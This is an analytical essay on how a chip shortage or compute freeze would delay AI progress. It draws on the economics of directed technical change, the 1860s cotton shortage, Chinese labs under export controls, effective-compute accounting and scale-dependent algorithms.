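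Such a trial would be expensive, and a company would be reluctant to deprive good researchers of chips for a year. It would also have to stop those teams from using the results of better-supplied colleagues, because that would make the shortage look less harmful than a worldwide one. Ho and Whitfill note that checking whether the resulting methods work at frontier scale could take as much compute as a frontier training run, and few organisations have that much.

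Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that uses AI agents in place of human researchers. A company could run many identical teams of agents and restrict what each team can read, though the results might not apply to people. A survey would be cheaper still. It would ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. For a chip shock, it should also ask what they would achieve with a tenth of the compute, because answers about doubling would say little about such a large cut.

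## Whether scarcity makes researchers find savings faster

Estimates of how much research a company could do with fewer chips usually assume that its researchers keep working on the same kinds of problem. In a shortage, they might instead drop other projects and look for ways to use less compute. If enough of them did so, algorithmic efficiency would grow faster after a shock than before it, and the delay could be even shorter than under independent progress. DeepSeek's work under export controls is the obvious example.

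### Directed technical change

The economic theory of directed technical change holds that the supply of inputs affects what people invent as well as how much they produce. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) describes two opposing forces. When an input becomes scarce, its price rises, so inventors gain more from each unit they save (the price effect). But people also use less of it, so an invention that uses it more efficiently has a smaller market (the market size effect).

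Suppose a new training method saves a tenth of a company's compute. If the company has a million chips, the method frees 100,000 of them. If a war has destroyed half its chips, the method frees 50,000, so the method is worth more than before the war only if the value of a chip has more than doubled.

Which effect wins depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between the scarce input and the alternatives. Hanlon (2013), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, gives the long-run result for two inputs as

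N₁/N₂ = (Z₁/Z₂)^(σ−1),

where Z is the supply of each input and N is the level of the technology that goes with it. If the relative supply of input 1 halves and σ is 0.5, its relative technology improves by 41%. If σ is 2, its relative technology falls by half, because inventors turn to the input that is still plentiful. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ for AI research run from about zero to 2.58, so they don't tell us which way a chip shortage would push. A low σ would also make the shortage itself more damaging.

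The theory is mainly about the direction of research, and changing that direction needn't speed up progress overall. *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* finds that a shortage of workers speeds up progress if new technology is strongly labour-saving, meaning that it makes an extra worker less valuable, but slows progress if technology strongly complements labour. Better algorithms don't clearly save chips in this sense, since a higher S makes each additional chip add more effective compute. If companies care about the logarithm of effective compute, the price and market size effects cancel exactly, because tripling S adds the same amount to the logarithm whatever C is.

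A shortage may also redirect little additional research effort toward saving compute. AI companies already spend more on compute than on salaries, so they have had a strong reason to look for savings even without a war.

### The cotton shortage of the 1860s

The American Civil War gave economists an unusually clean test of the theory. In 1860 the American South supplied 77% of Britain's raw cotton and India 17%. The Union navy blockaded Southern ports from April 1861, and the British cotton industry's output fell by as much as half. Mills turned to Indian cotton, which was dirtier, had shorter fibres, and had small seeds that existing machines struggled to remove.

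In the published version of the study, Hanlon (2015) used patents to find out how inventors responded. According to Hanlon's supplement, the data cover all 118,863 British patents from 1855 to 1883, which the Patent Office had sorted into 146 categories. Three kinds of machinery mattered most for Indian cotton: gins, which remove the seeds; openers and scutchers, which loosen the fibres and beat out dirt; and the parts of carding machines that remove the remaining dirt. Hanlon compared patents for these before, during and after the war with patents in 19 other groups of spinning technology, which show roughly what would have happened without the shortage. The war had nothing to do with British textile technology, and the British government hardly intervened in the market.

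Before the war, the three groups made up about 4–6% of the patents in the comparison. Hanlon's 2014 manuscript reports that their share rose above 15% during the war, peaked in 1863 and was back to 6% by 1867. Patents in these groups roughly tripled relative to the other groups. To test whether chance could explain this, Hanlon repeated the calculation for all 1,540 ways of choosing three groups out of 22, and practically none gave an effect as large. The number of patents whose owners later paid to keep them in force also increased, though that result is less certain under a stricter test.

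The new machines seem to have worked. Hanlon estimates that mills wasted 22% of their Indian cotton in 1862 and 15.5–17.9% in 1866–68, so each pound yielded about 5–8% more yarn. The gain came within a few years, but it was small compared with the loss of up to half the industry's output.

It also came from making a substitute usable. The waste from other cotton stayed at about 10%. In the 2013 draft, Hanlon found no strong response in combing machines, which wasted the most cotton, and concluded that inventors weren't trying to economise on cotton in general. The theory predicts this, because American and Indian cotton could replace each other fairly easily (σ was probably about 2 or higher). The study is therefore good evidence that a shortage can redirect invention quickly, but weaker evidence that AI researchers would learn to manage with fewer calculations. The closest equivalent to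 the new cotton gins would be software that makes inferior chips useful.

Energy is a better parallel for an input that has no good substitute. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson estimate that fossil energy's share of income will rise to a little below 10% in the long run, and that it would go to 100% if research couldn't be directed towards saving energy. Such savings can eventually be very large, but a three-year chip shock leaves much less time for them.

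### Chinese developers under export controls

The most direct evidence comes from the models of Chinese AI companies, which have worked for years with restricted access to advanced chips. According to DeepSeek's technical report on its V4 models (2026), when V4-Pro, the larger model, works with a text of a million tokens (words or parts of words), it needs 27% of the calculations per token that the earlier V3.2 needed, and 10% of the memory for storing what it has already read. DeepSeek also found a way for chips to exchange data while they calculate, so that slower connections between them matter less. This made models run 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast in ordinary use. DeepSeek tested the method on Nvidia's chips and on Huawei's, which can serve as a substitute.

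Neither saving raises algorithmic efficiency as timeline models define it. The first applies to running a model, not training it. It would still help research, because reinforcement learning and AI coding agents both require running models a lot. The second gets more calculations out of each chip, so where it applies to training, it belongs in C.

Training takes roughly six calculations per active parameter (one of the adjustable numbers a model uses for each token) for every token of training text. V4-Flash, the smaller model, has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, so its training took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ calculations. Epoch AI puts V3.2 at 4.2 × 10²⁴. In DeepSeek's own tests, the basic version of V4-Flash beat V3.2's on most benchmarks, so the company had cut the compute needed to match V3.2 by at least 40% in around half a year. That is roughly a threefold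 improvement per year, the same as the standard estimate for the whole industry. The true saving could be larger, since V4-Flash did better than V3.2, but these figures don't suggest unusually fast progress. DeepSeek also used more compute when it could. By the same rule, V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ calculations, more than twice as many as V3.2.

Epoch AI's data allow a wider comparison. The scores in the table are from its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale:

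| Model | Developer | Release | Training calculations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, updated | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
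| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

The most interesting comparison is between Qwen3 and gpt-oss-120b, which used about the same compute and appeared within two weeks of each other. Qwen3, the Chinese model, scored five points higher. We would expect this if scarcity had led Chinese researchers to use compute more efficiently. However, the margins of error overlap (142 to 153 for Qwen3, 135 to 148 for gpt-oss-120b), and OpenAI had little reason to put its best methods into a model it was giving away.

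The Chinese companies have also kept up surprisingly well. DeepSeek's training compute rose by only 5% between the updated R1 and V3.2, while frontier training runs grew far faster. Yet the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have stayed roughly three to seven months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's index since R1, according to Interconnects. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI first estimated the average gap at three months, and in May 2026 it estimated four. DeepSeek estimates V4-Pro's lag in reasoning at three to six months.

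The lag looks longer on some other tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks, from an October 2026 finding, and one of about seven months on a spatial reasoning test based on furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't prepare for as easily, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may come from testers running Chinese models through outside providers that degrade their performance. But if even part of the difference is real, the Chinese models have saved less compute than the table suggests.

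### Catching up and moving ahead

Even if the savings are as large as they look, these companies were mostly matching what others had already done. A follower knows that a capability is possible and often has a good idea how the leader achieved it, so it can skip many failed experiments. It can also save compute by distilling the leader's model.

In the table, the updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with an eighth of the training compute. If researchers discovered better algorithms at that pace, efficiency would grow more than 4,000-fold a year. Almost all of the gap must have some other explanation, such as the advantages of following another company or differences in what the two companies were trying to build.

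In a worldwide freeze, the leading companies would keep their existing data centres, and followers could keep learning from those companies for a while. But a company four months behind the frontier would have only about four months of others' progress to copy. For most of a three-year freeze, the industry's progress would depend on new discoveries, and Chinese companies' success at following is little evidence of how fast those would come. If the shock destroyed the largest data centres, followers would have less to copy from the start.

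Some of the Chinese work is original, and DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, so compute-rich companies can adopt them now. That improves today's algorithms, but it also means a future shock wouldn't produce the same savings again.

### What a scarcity response would do to the delay

None of the main timeline models includes a term that makes researchers better at finding savings when chips are scarce. In the CES models, labour can replace some of the missing compute, which reduces the slowdown but can't turn it into a speedup. GATE comes closest, because it can shift spending from chips to software research when chips become expensive, but a bigger research budget improves its algorithms only a little.

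Researchers would have to respond very strongly to scarcity to cancel the delay. In the running example under independent progress, algorithmic efficiency would need to grow ninefold a year during the freeze instead of threefold. If scarcity raised that growth to fourfold a year, the delay would fall from 1.5 years to 1.1.

Under Jones's law, with both exponents at 1, how much faster savings would shorten the delay depends heavily on the milestone. If researchers found savings twice as fast during the freeze with the same number of chips, S would reach 7.6 by the end of the freeze instead of 4.3. The delay to a milestone of nine times today's effective compute would then fall from 2.5 years to 2.1. But AI would reach the five-year milestone only about two days sooner, because research done during the freeze matters little by then.

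## Why better algorithms must be trained into a model before they count

A better training method improves AI capabilities only once developers use it to train a model, which takes chips. Modelers can fairly safely leave this step out of timeline models while compute keeps growing, but after a large loss of chips, including it can change the forecast delay severalfold.

The 2026 LessWrong post on a tenfold cut in compute objects to calculating effective compute as C × S when C is all the training compute a company has accumulated so far. Multiplying that total by today's algorithmic efficiency, S, treats old calculations as if they had used algorithms that had not yet been invented. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ calculations, and its researchers then triple algorithmic efficiency without training another model. The product rises to 3 × 10²⁵, although the company still has the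 same model.

### Counting training as it happens

The post's author instead adds up effective compute as the company does the training:

dE/dt = T × S.

E is the effective compute that has gone into the best model, T is the training compute spent per year, and S is algorithmic efficiency at the time. Each calculation permanently counts at the efficiency of the day the company ran it. E is a stock and T is the flow that adds to it, so a better algorithm raises only the value of training compute spent from then on.

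On a steady path, the two methods give almost the same forecasts. If T and S both triple every year, C × S is always twice E, and a modeller who fits the model to existing AI systems removes that constant factor without noticing. About 89% of E then comes from the latest year of training, so few of the calculations are badly out of date. The forecasts diverge only when T leaves its steady path abruptly, as it would in a supply shock.

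Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software* (2025) had already counted training this way, to ask whether training time would stop a software-only singularity. In its example, a company spends 100 days training an AI that can do all AI research, then splits the same chips equally between research and further training. After 60 more days, its algorithms are four times as efficient, but the AI's effective training compute has grown only 1.6-fold. Sixty days on half the chips provides only as much computing as 30 days of the original run, and the company did much of that training before the algorithms had improved much.

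With these numbers, software progress becomes infinite after about 16 months, compared with five months if every improvement took effect immediately. Across the parameter values in the note, training makes the process 3 to 3.5 times as long if the first training run took 100 days, and 2 to 2.5 times as long if it took 30 days.

The LessWrong post attributes the error to the AI Futures Model, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and GATE, but this seems wrong about GATE. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* also describes GATE as multiplying software efficiency by training compute. In *GATE*'s equation, however, the largest training run grows at each moment by the effective compute then allocated to training, which is the same as T × S. GATE applies better software to every existing chip at once, which is correct because an old chip can run new code.

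Davidson's model is a less clear case. His report for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving multiplies software efficiency by hardware performance per dollar and by the money spent on the *largest training run*. If a company trains each new model from scratch, with the latest methods and in a run of roughly constant length, it would get a model worth C × S. The objection applies if C means everything the company has ever spent on training, or if a modeller leaves C unchanged after the chips are gone.

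### Two wrong answers to a tenfold cut

Suppose a company permanently loses nine tenths of its computing power. A model built on C × S has no variable for how much training happens each year, so the modeller has to decide what happens to C.

One option is to divide C by ten, which makes effective compute, and therefore capability, fall tenfold on the first day. But the company still has its best model and can keep training it. According to the post, dividing C by ten overstates the slowdown because it treats the company as if it had to start from scratch on the smaller budget.

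The other option is to keep C and let it grow at a tenth of the old rate, while S keeps rising and multiplies the whole stock. Progress then slows by only about half if compute and algorithms had been contributing equally, or by less if algorithms had been contributing more. This estimate understates the slowdown, because the company can use its new algorithms only in the training it still does, which runs at a tenth of the old rate.

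The table applies each method to the growth rates of the running example, with effective compute set at 1 on the day of the cut. To isolate the accounting, it assumes that algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling:

| Effective compute after | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 9 | 81 | 729 |
| Tenfold cut, C × S with C kept | 3.3 | 11 | 36 |
| Tenfold cut, training counted as it happens | 1.4 | 2.6 | 6.2 |
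| Tenfold cut, C × S with C divided by ten | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Without a shock, effective compute doubles in about four months. After the cut, doubling takes seven months if the modeller leaves C unchanged, 20 months if the modeller counts training as it happens, and 33 months if the modeller divides C by ten. The gap between seven and 33 months comes entirely from how the modeller accounts for C.

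### The slowdown factor

The table leaves out the cut's effect on research. The post's author derives a formula that includes it by comparing a company whose compute stops growing with one whose compute falls tenfold and then stops growing. The second company takes N times as long as the first to get from one level of capability to the next, where N is the slowdown.

At any given capability, the first company adds effective compute at the rate T × S. The second has a tenth of the training compute, so it would progress a tenth as fast if its algorithms were equally good. If it progresses 1/N as fast, its algorithms must be 10/N times as efficient as the first company's. Its researchers have more time to find this extra efficiency because the company takes longer to reach the same capability.

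With T fixed, E and S eventually grow at the same percentage rate. If S grows faster than E, each year's training raises E by a larger percentage than the year before, until the two rates match. N is therefore also the ratio between the two companies' rates of algorithmic progress.

Jones's law gives a second expression for that ratio. It makes the growth rate of S equal to research effort divided by S^β. Suppose the cut reduces research effort by a factor k. The second company's researchers then do 1/k as much work, and they face harder problems because their algorithms are already 10/N times as efficient. Their rate of progress is lower by

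N = k × (10/N)^β.

Multiplying both sides by N^β gives N^(1+β) = k × 10^β, so

N = (k × 10^β)^(1/(1+β)).

If β is extremely large, N approaches 10. Algorithms hardly improve however long people work on them, so both companies have practically the same ones, and the company with a tenth of the chips takes ten times as long. If β is zero, past progress doesn't make new progress harder, and N equals k, the loss of research effort. For values in between, N is a weighted average of k and 10 on a logarithmic scale, with more weight on 10 as β rises.

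With k = 4 and β = 1, N is the square root of 40, or about 6.3. At each level of capability, the smaller company's algorithms are about 1.6 times as efficient as its rival's.

| Loss of research effort (k) | β = 0 | β = 0.3 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.9 | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The AI Futures Model has diminishing returns to experiment compute, so its k for a tenfold cut is at most about 4.5, and about 2.2 if labour and compute have equal weights.

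The formula describes the long-run pace of progress. On the day of the cut, the company has the same algorithms but a tenth of the training compute, so progress is at first ten times slower, and the slowdown then eases. In the running example with k = 4 and β = 1, the first doubling of effective compute takes 8.4 times as long as it would with compute frozen. An 18-fold increase takes three years with frozen compute and nearly 21 years after the cut, which is 6.9 times as long. The ratio falls toward 6.3 as the milestone gets further away.

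The delay can also be substantial even when N is low. Under independent progress, k is 1 and β is effectively zero, so N is 1. The smaller company eventually advances as fast as the one with frozen compute, but it remains about 2.1 years behind, because algorithmic efficiency takes that long to grow tenfold if it triples every year.

### The simulation

The post estimates N with realistic inputs by rebuilding the AI Futures Model so that training counts as it happens, then running it many times with parameters drawn from the model's own ranges. A tenfold cut slowed progress about sixfold in the median run, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. N didn't depend much on how capable AI was when the cut came, staying between 5.2 and about 6 with every parameter at its median.

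These runs start late in AI development, when AI does much of the research and the shortage of experiments is severe. Asked about an earlier cut, the author reported a median of about 5 for one that comes two years before an Automated Coder, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* defines as an AI that could replace a leading project's entire coding staff. The direction makes sense because human researchers contribute more at that earlier stage and don't disappear with the chips, so research effort falls by less.

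Most of the spread in N comes from uncertainty about how fast algorithms are improving today. That rate isn't in the formula, but it probably affects N through β. If research effort has been growing at a known pace, faster progress implies a lower β, meaning that ideas haven't been getting much harder to find, and a lower β brings N closer to k. For instance, suppose a company's compute has been tripling every year and a tenfold change in compute changes research effort fourfold. Epoch AI's Ho gives an 80% interval for software progress of twofold to 50-fold a year. By the long-run form of Jones's law, the low end would imply a β of about 0.95 and an N of 6.3, and the high end a β of about 0.17 and an N of about 4.6.

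The other main source of spread is how strongly research depends on experiment compute at the margin, which sets k. The modellers estimated this by polling AI researchers. Researchers whose compute has risen every year may misjudge what they could do with a tenth of it, so an 80% interval based on their answers is probably too narrow.

The word "sixfold" can also mislead, because the comparison is with a company whose compute has stopped growing. That company is already progressing more slowly than it would with new chips arriving every year, so the slowdown relative to ordinary growth is larger than N. The simulation also keeps the AI Futures Model's fixed split of compute.

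### Starting again, and improving without training

The equation for E treats AI development as a single training run that never ends. *GATE* makes the same simplification, arguing that companies now update their models through many overlapping phases of training, and that budgets grow so quickly that the latest training outweighs everything earlier. The second argument fails after a tenfold cut. In the example with algorithms tripling, the first year of reduced training supplies only 29% of the effective compute in the company's model at the end of that year. The rest comes from training done before the cut, which would be very expensive to replace.

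If a new method requires a different architecture, a company has to train a new model from scratch. Forethought puts the time to train a leading system at about three months. On a tenth of the chips, the same run would take two and a half years with the same algorithms. If algorithms tripled in efficiency every year, the company would finish sooner by waiting 11 months and then training for another 11, but it would still need almost two years to get back to where it started. The simulation leaves out this delay.

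Distilling the old model into the new one might recover much of the loss with less compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a smaller copy of the language model BERT that kept 97% of its capabilities and took about 3% of the compute used to train the original. If a company could do something similar with a frontier model, changing the architecture would set it back weeks or months rather than years. The new model would still need ordinary training to surpass the old one, and it isn't clear that distillation works as well between very different architectures.

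Some improvements need no training. Forethought lists better prompts, better use of tools, and storing a model's numbers at lower precision so that it takes less compute to run, and suggests that fine-tuning might be quick enough to treat the same way. These gains reach existing models almost immediately, so C × S with the old C is more accurate for them. If such gains make up much of future progress, the simulated slowdown is too large.

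A company can also get more from an existing model by running it for longer on each problem. In one of *GATE*'s examples, using 100 times as much compute to run a model improves its results as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. But this also requires chips, so after a tenfold cut in chip supply, a company could do it only for a few of its most valuable problems.

### When deliveries stop but the chips survive

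If a shock destroys factories but leaves the installed chips intact, T stays at its current level instead of falling as it would if nine tenths of the compute in use were lost. The company can then keep adding to its models at today's rate with steadily better algorithms.

In the running example, T is frozen for three years and then starts tripling again, while S triples throughout. Effective compute reaches 53 by the end of the freeze. From then on it is

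E = 26 + 9^t / 27,

where t is the number of years since the shock began. AI reaches the milestone of 59,049 after 6.5 years, a delay of 1.5 years. C × S gives the same delay to within two hours, because by then almost all the training in the model dates from after the freeze.

For nearer milestones, counting training as it happens actually shortens the delay:

| Milestone (multiple of today's effective compute) | Delay, C × S | Delay, training counted as it happens |
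|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 years | 0.1 years |
| 9 | 1 year | 0.5 years |
| 27 | 1.5 years | 0.9 years |
| 81 | 1.5 years | 1.3 years |
| 59,049 | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |

When compute has been tripling every year, a company's current machines can quickly do more training than it did on all its earlier, smaller stocks. Another year on the same machines adds four times as much effective compute as the company has accumulated so far. The running example's C × S leaves this out because it fixes the size of the training run while the number of chips is fixed.

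The right column is more accurate if a company can keep training the same model for years, and the middle column is more accurate if companies keep training new models from scratch in runs of a few months. Current practice has elements of both, so the delay to a milestone that AI would otherwise reach within a year probably falls between the two columns.

The accounting also makes little difference to the distant milestone when algorithmic progress depends on compute. With both exponents in Jones's law set to 1, the delay is still almost exactly three years.

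The sixfold slowdown also requires that the lost compute isn't replaced. If a war destroyed nine tenths of the installed chips but the factories delivered as many new ones as they would have without the war, the industry would have more than twice its original stock after a year. Under independent progress, a milestone one year away would then come about ten weeks late, and one five years away about a day late. Compute would stay at a tenth of its expected level only if the factories were lost along with the data centres, or if a government kept the surviving chips switched off.

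## Whether new algorithms pay off without larger training runs

Timeline models usually treat a better algorithm as a fixed multiplier, so a method that triples algorithmic efficiency does so for training runs of every size. But some algorithms are *scale-dependent*, meaning that their advantage over older methods grows with the size of the training run. A company that can't enlarge its runs gets only part of the benefit from these algorithms, even if it retrains its models promptly.

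Modellers have mostly had to assume that algorithmic progress reduces compute requirements at the same rate for training runs of every size. In their benchmark study, Ho and colleagues suggested that requirements might fall faster for runs of 10²⁵ calculations than for runs of 10²¹, but they didn't have enough data to test this, so they made the same assumption.

### Two methods with different slopes

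A language model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts text. As training compute grows, loss falls towards a floor, and the excess above the floor shrinks by a roughly constant percentage for each tenfold increase in compute. Suppose the excess is proportional to C^(−0.06) with an old method and C^(−0.08) with a new one. Ten times the compute then cuts it by 13% with the old method and 17% with the new one. Suppose also that a run of 10¹⁸ calculations with the new method matches one of 2 × 10¹⁸ with the old:

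| Run with the new method | Run with the old method for the same loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 2× |
| 10²¹ | 2 × 10²² | 20× |
| 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 200× |

From one row to the next, the new method's training compute grows a thousandfold and its excess loss falls by 42%. The old method's compute has to grow ten-thousandfold for the same improvement. The saving therefore grows tenfold from row to row, which is in proportion to the cube root of the new method's training compute.

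If a company triples the size of its training runs every year, the new method's compute saving over the old one grows about 1.44-fold a year, even if nobody invents anything else. This looks like algorithmic progress of 44% a year, but it stops when the runs stop growing.

In the running example, algorithmic efficiency (S) triples every year without a shock. Suppose a third of that growth, measured in logarithms, comes from larger runs, and the rest comes from new ideas that keep arriving during the freeze at their old pace. After t years

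S = 3^(2t/3) × C^(1/3).

At the end of the three-year freeze C is still 1, so S is 9 instead of 27. Effective compute, C × S, is now proportional to C^(4/3), which makes the missing chips more costly than under ordinary independent progress. The delay rises from 1.5 years to two. If larger runs account for a share s of the growth in S, a freeze of L years gives

delay = L × (1 + s) / 2.

| Share of S's growth that needs larger runs | S after the three-year freeze | Delay |
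|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 1.5 years |
| One third | 9 | 2.0 years |
| Half | 5.2 | 2.25 years |
| All | 1 | 3.0 years |

Scale dependence mainly matters to forecasters who expect researchers to keep finding new algorithms without new chips. Under Jones's law with both exponents at 1, scale dependence can add little, because the delay without it was already close to three years, the most that a three-year freeze can cause.

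Losing installed chips also reduces effective compute more than proportionally. If a company has to train its next model in a run a tenth the size, the new method's saving falls by a factor of about 2.2, so the run's effective compute, measured against the old method, is about 22 times smaller.

### Experiments on past algorithms

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) rebuilt old language models to estimate how much past progress was of this kind. They started from the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that algorithms had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and looked for the innovations that could account for it.

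They began with ablations, experiments that change one component at a time. They replaced a modern component of a small transformer (3.6 million parameters) with an older one, trained the model, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Moving the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a steady range, cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. The Adam optimiser cut it by a factor of 1.67, a newer way of encoding word positions by 1.44, and a better activation function by 1.17. The choice of learning-rate schedule made almost no difference.

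These changes were worth even less together than their individual figures imply. Multiplying the separate gains from four changes made since 2017 gives 3.55×, but a transformer with all four was only 1.33 times as efficient as one with none. Testing parts one at a time exaggerates their value, possibly because an old part does more harm in a modern network than in the one it was designed for. Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, even after adding published estimates for innovations they couldn't test.

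They then compared designs at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. Before the transformer appeared in 2017, the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one word at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating the curves to the larger training runs of 2017 gives a ratio of about 77. By contrast, the modern transformer and the one without the recent changes improved with compute at nearly the same rate.

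The other scale-dependent change was a new rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and co-authors advised increasing model size faster than the amount of text. The Chinchilla paper of 2022 showed that the two should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues took Chinchilla's rule as correct and calculated how much compute the older rule wasted. The two rules gave similar results at the scales Kaplan's group had tested, but the waste grew with larger runs and reached 3.7-fold at 2023 compute levels. If compute had stopped growing in 2020, the newer rule would have saved much less.

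The study reconstructs a total gain of 3,360× by 2023. The earlier estimate is about 6.5 times as large. Replacing LSTMs with transformers accounts for 352× and the Chinchilla rule for 3.7×, which together make up 88% of the reconstructed gain on a logarithmic scale.

A freeze would also have prevented less than 88% of the progress, because transformers were about six times as efficient as LSTMs even in very small runs, and companies would have had that gain without any growth in compute. The figure does show how uneven progress has been. The transformer was a single invention, and most of its eventual benefit came from using it in much larger runs.

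### Why the measured rate depends on the comparison

Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger transformers that use a *mixture of experts*, a design in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% each year, because LSTMs fall further behind as the training runs grow. The same models are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the measured rate of progress is zero when ordinary transformers are the baseline.

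Gundlach and colleagues put the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year, so a 63% annual gain means the advantage over LSTMs grows roughly with the cube root of compute, as in the numerical case above.

The choice of reference method changes the measured rate of progress but needn't change the forecast delay. In the running example with s at one third, efficiency triples each year when measured against the old method. Against the new method it grows only 1.7-fold a year, all of it from new ideas, but the milestone is also a smaller multiple of today's effective compute, so the delay is still two years. It would be a mistake, though, to assume that the whole rate measured against an old method would continue through a freeze.

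The rate also depends on the size of the training runs. Cunningham and colleagues read the same study as showing pre-training progress of about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. In logarithms, the small-scale rate is 44% of the frontier rate. If the other 56% depended on larger runs, the delay in the running example would be about 2.3 years. This estimate is rough because a freeze today would hold companies at a very large scale, and nobody has measured how fast algorithms improve when runs stay at that size.

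Scale dependence also undermines a shortcut in many timeline models. If capability depends only on the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, a modeller can measure the effect of more compute and assume that better algorithms have the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this assumption fails if algorithms help more at larger scales. The usual scaling studies would then measure only the effect of compute.

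### A model in which algorithms wait for compute

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of how this could work. In the notation used here, their equation is

effective compute = min(S, C) × C.

While S is below C, effective compute is the usual product, S × C, and better algorithms have their full effect on capability. Once S passes C, effective compute stays at C² until training compute grows, so further algorithmic improvements have no effect.

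In the running example, S and C start equal, so the limit applies as soon as the freeze begins. Researchers still increase S 27-fold over the three years, but effective compute stays at 1. S keeps its 27-fold lead after the freeze, but the industry never uses it. AI reaches the milestone three years late, the same delay as if researchers had made no progress during the freeze.

The delay is shorter if today's algorithms are still well short of what today's compute can support. If C starts at nine times S, with the milestone still at 59,049 times the starting level of effective compute, new algorithms yield gains for the first two years of the freeze and the delay falls to two years. If C starts at 27 times S, they yield gains throughout the freeze and the delay returns to 1.5 years. Each additional year of gains during the freeze shortens the delay by half a year. These delays are not estimates,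 because the equation is illustrative and nobody knows how far today's algorithms are from what today's compute can support.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer a reason why past progress may give an exaggerated impression of how much new algorithms depend on scale. Perhaps researchers have found methods that suit large runs because companies kept enlarging their runs. Researchers had little reason to look for algorithms that needed more compute than anyone had, and couldn't have tested them. Under a long shortage, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Scale dependence would then be less of an obstacle, provided they found such methods within three years.

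### What follows for progress on fixed compute

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) is the fullest discussion of what these findings imply. It uses the original version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, which put the total gain in algorithmic efficiency from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400×. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ calculations, the gain would have been only 155×, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven.

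Half speed would still be substantial progress, but almost all of it comes from the switch to transformers. Forethought notes that the doubling time at fixed compute would be far longer without that switch. An eight-year average that includes one very large jump is therefore a poor guide to progress during a three-year freeze. The delay could be short if researchers made a comparable discovery during the freeze and it worked at existing scales, but it would be much closer to three years if they made only the small improvements found in the ablations.

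Forethought thinks the study may even understate how much algorithmic gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture of experts as a fixed twofold gain. *Towards Greater Leverage* estimates a gain of 7× at 10²² calculations, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts* estimates 20× at 10²⁰. Both papers find that the gain increases with compute, although they disagree about its size.

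It is still unclear how fast algorithms would improve if compute stayed fixed. Forethought describes two possibilities. In the first, researchers draw ideas from a common pool, and an idea that triples efficiency today would also triple it in any later year. In the second, each level of compute opens a new pool of ideas, because some methods only become useful at that scale. More compute per experiment also makes good ideas easier to recognise, since they beat a well-tuned older method by a wider margin.

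On the second picture, past rates of progress are too high to apply if compute is frozen, because they include gains from opening new pools. They are also a less reliable guide, because the pool available at today's scale could be much richer or poorer than earlier ones. Forethought concludes that accepting scale dependence could reasonably move a forecast in either direction. For a chip shock, I would put more weight on the downward correction, because it rests on measurements, while the richness of today's pool is a guess.

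The same reasoning applies to proposals to cap the size of training runs, which would restrict large runs much as a freeze does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes limiting runs to 10²⁴ calculations. It also proposes restricting research, partly because the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. Forethought argues that if much of that fall depends on larger runs, a cap would remain effective for longer than its designers expect, and restricting research would be less necessary.

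### Finding large-scale methods with small runs

Scale dependence could also slow the arrival of new ideas, which the delay formula above assumes is constant. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) tested several well-known advances on a small model. Those it had classed as compute-dependent had no effect or made the model slightly worse, while the others helped at every scale tested. A laboratory that tested the compute-dependent methods only in small runs would therefore have rejected them.

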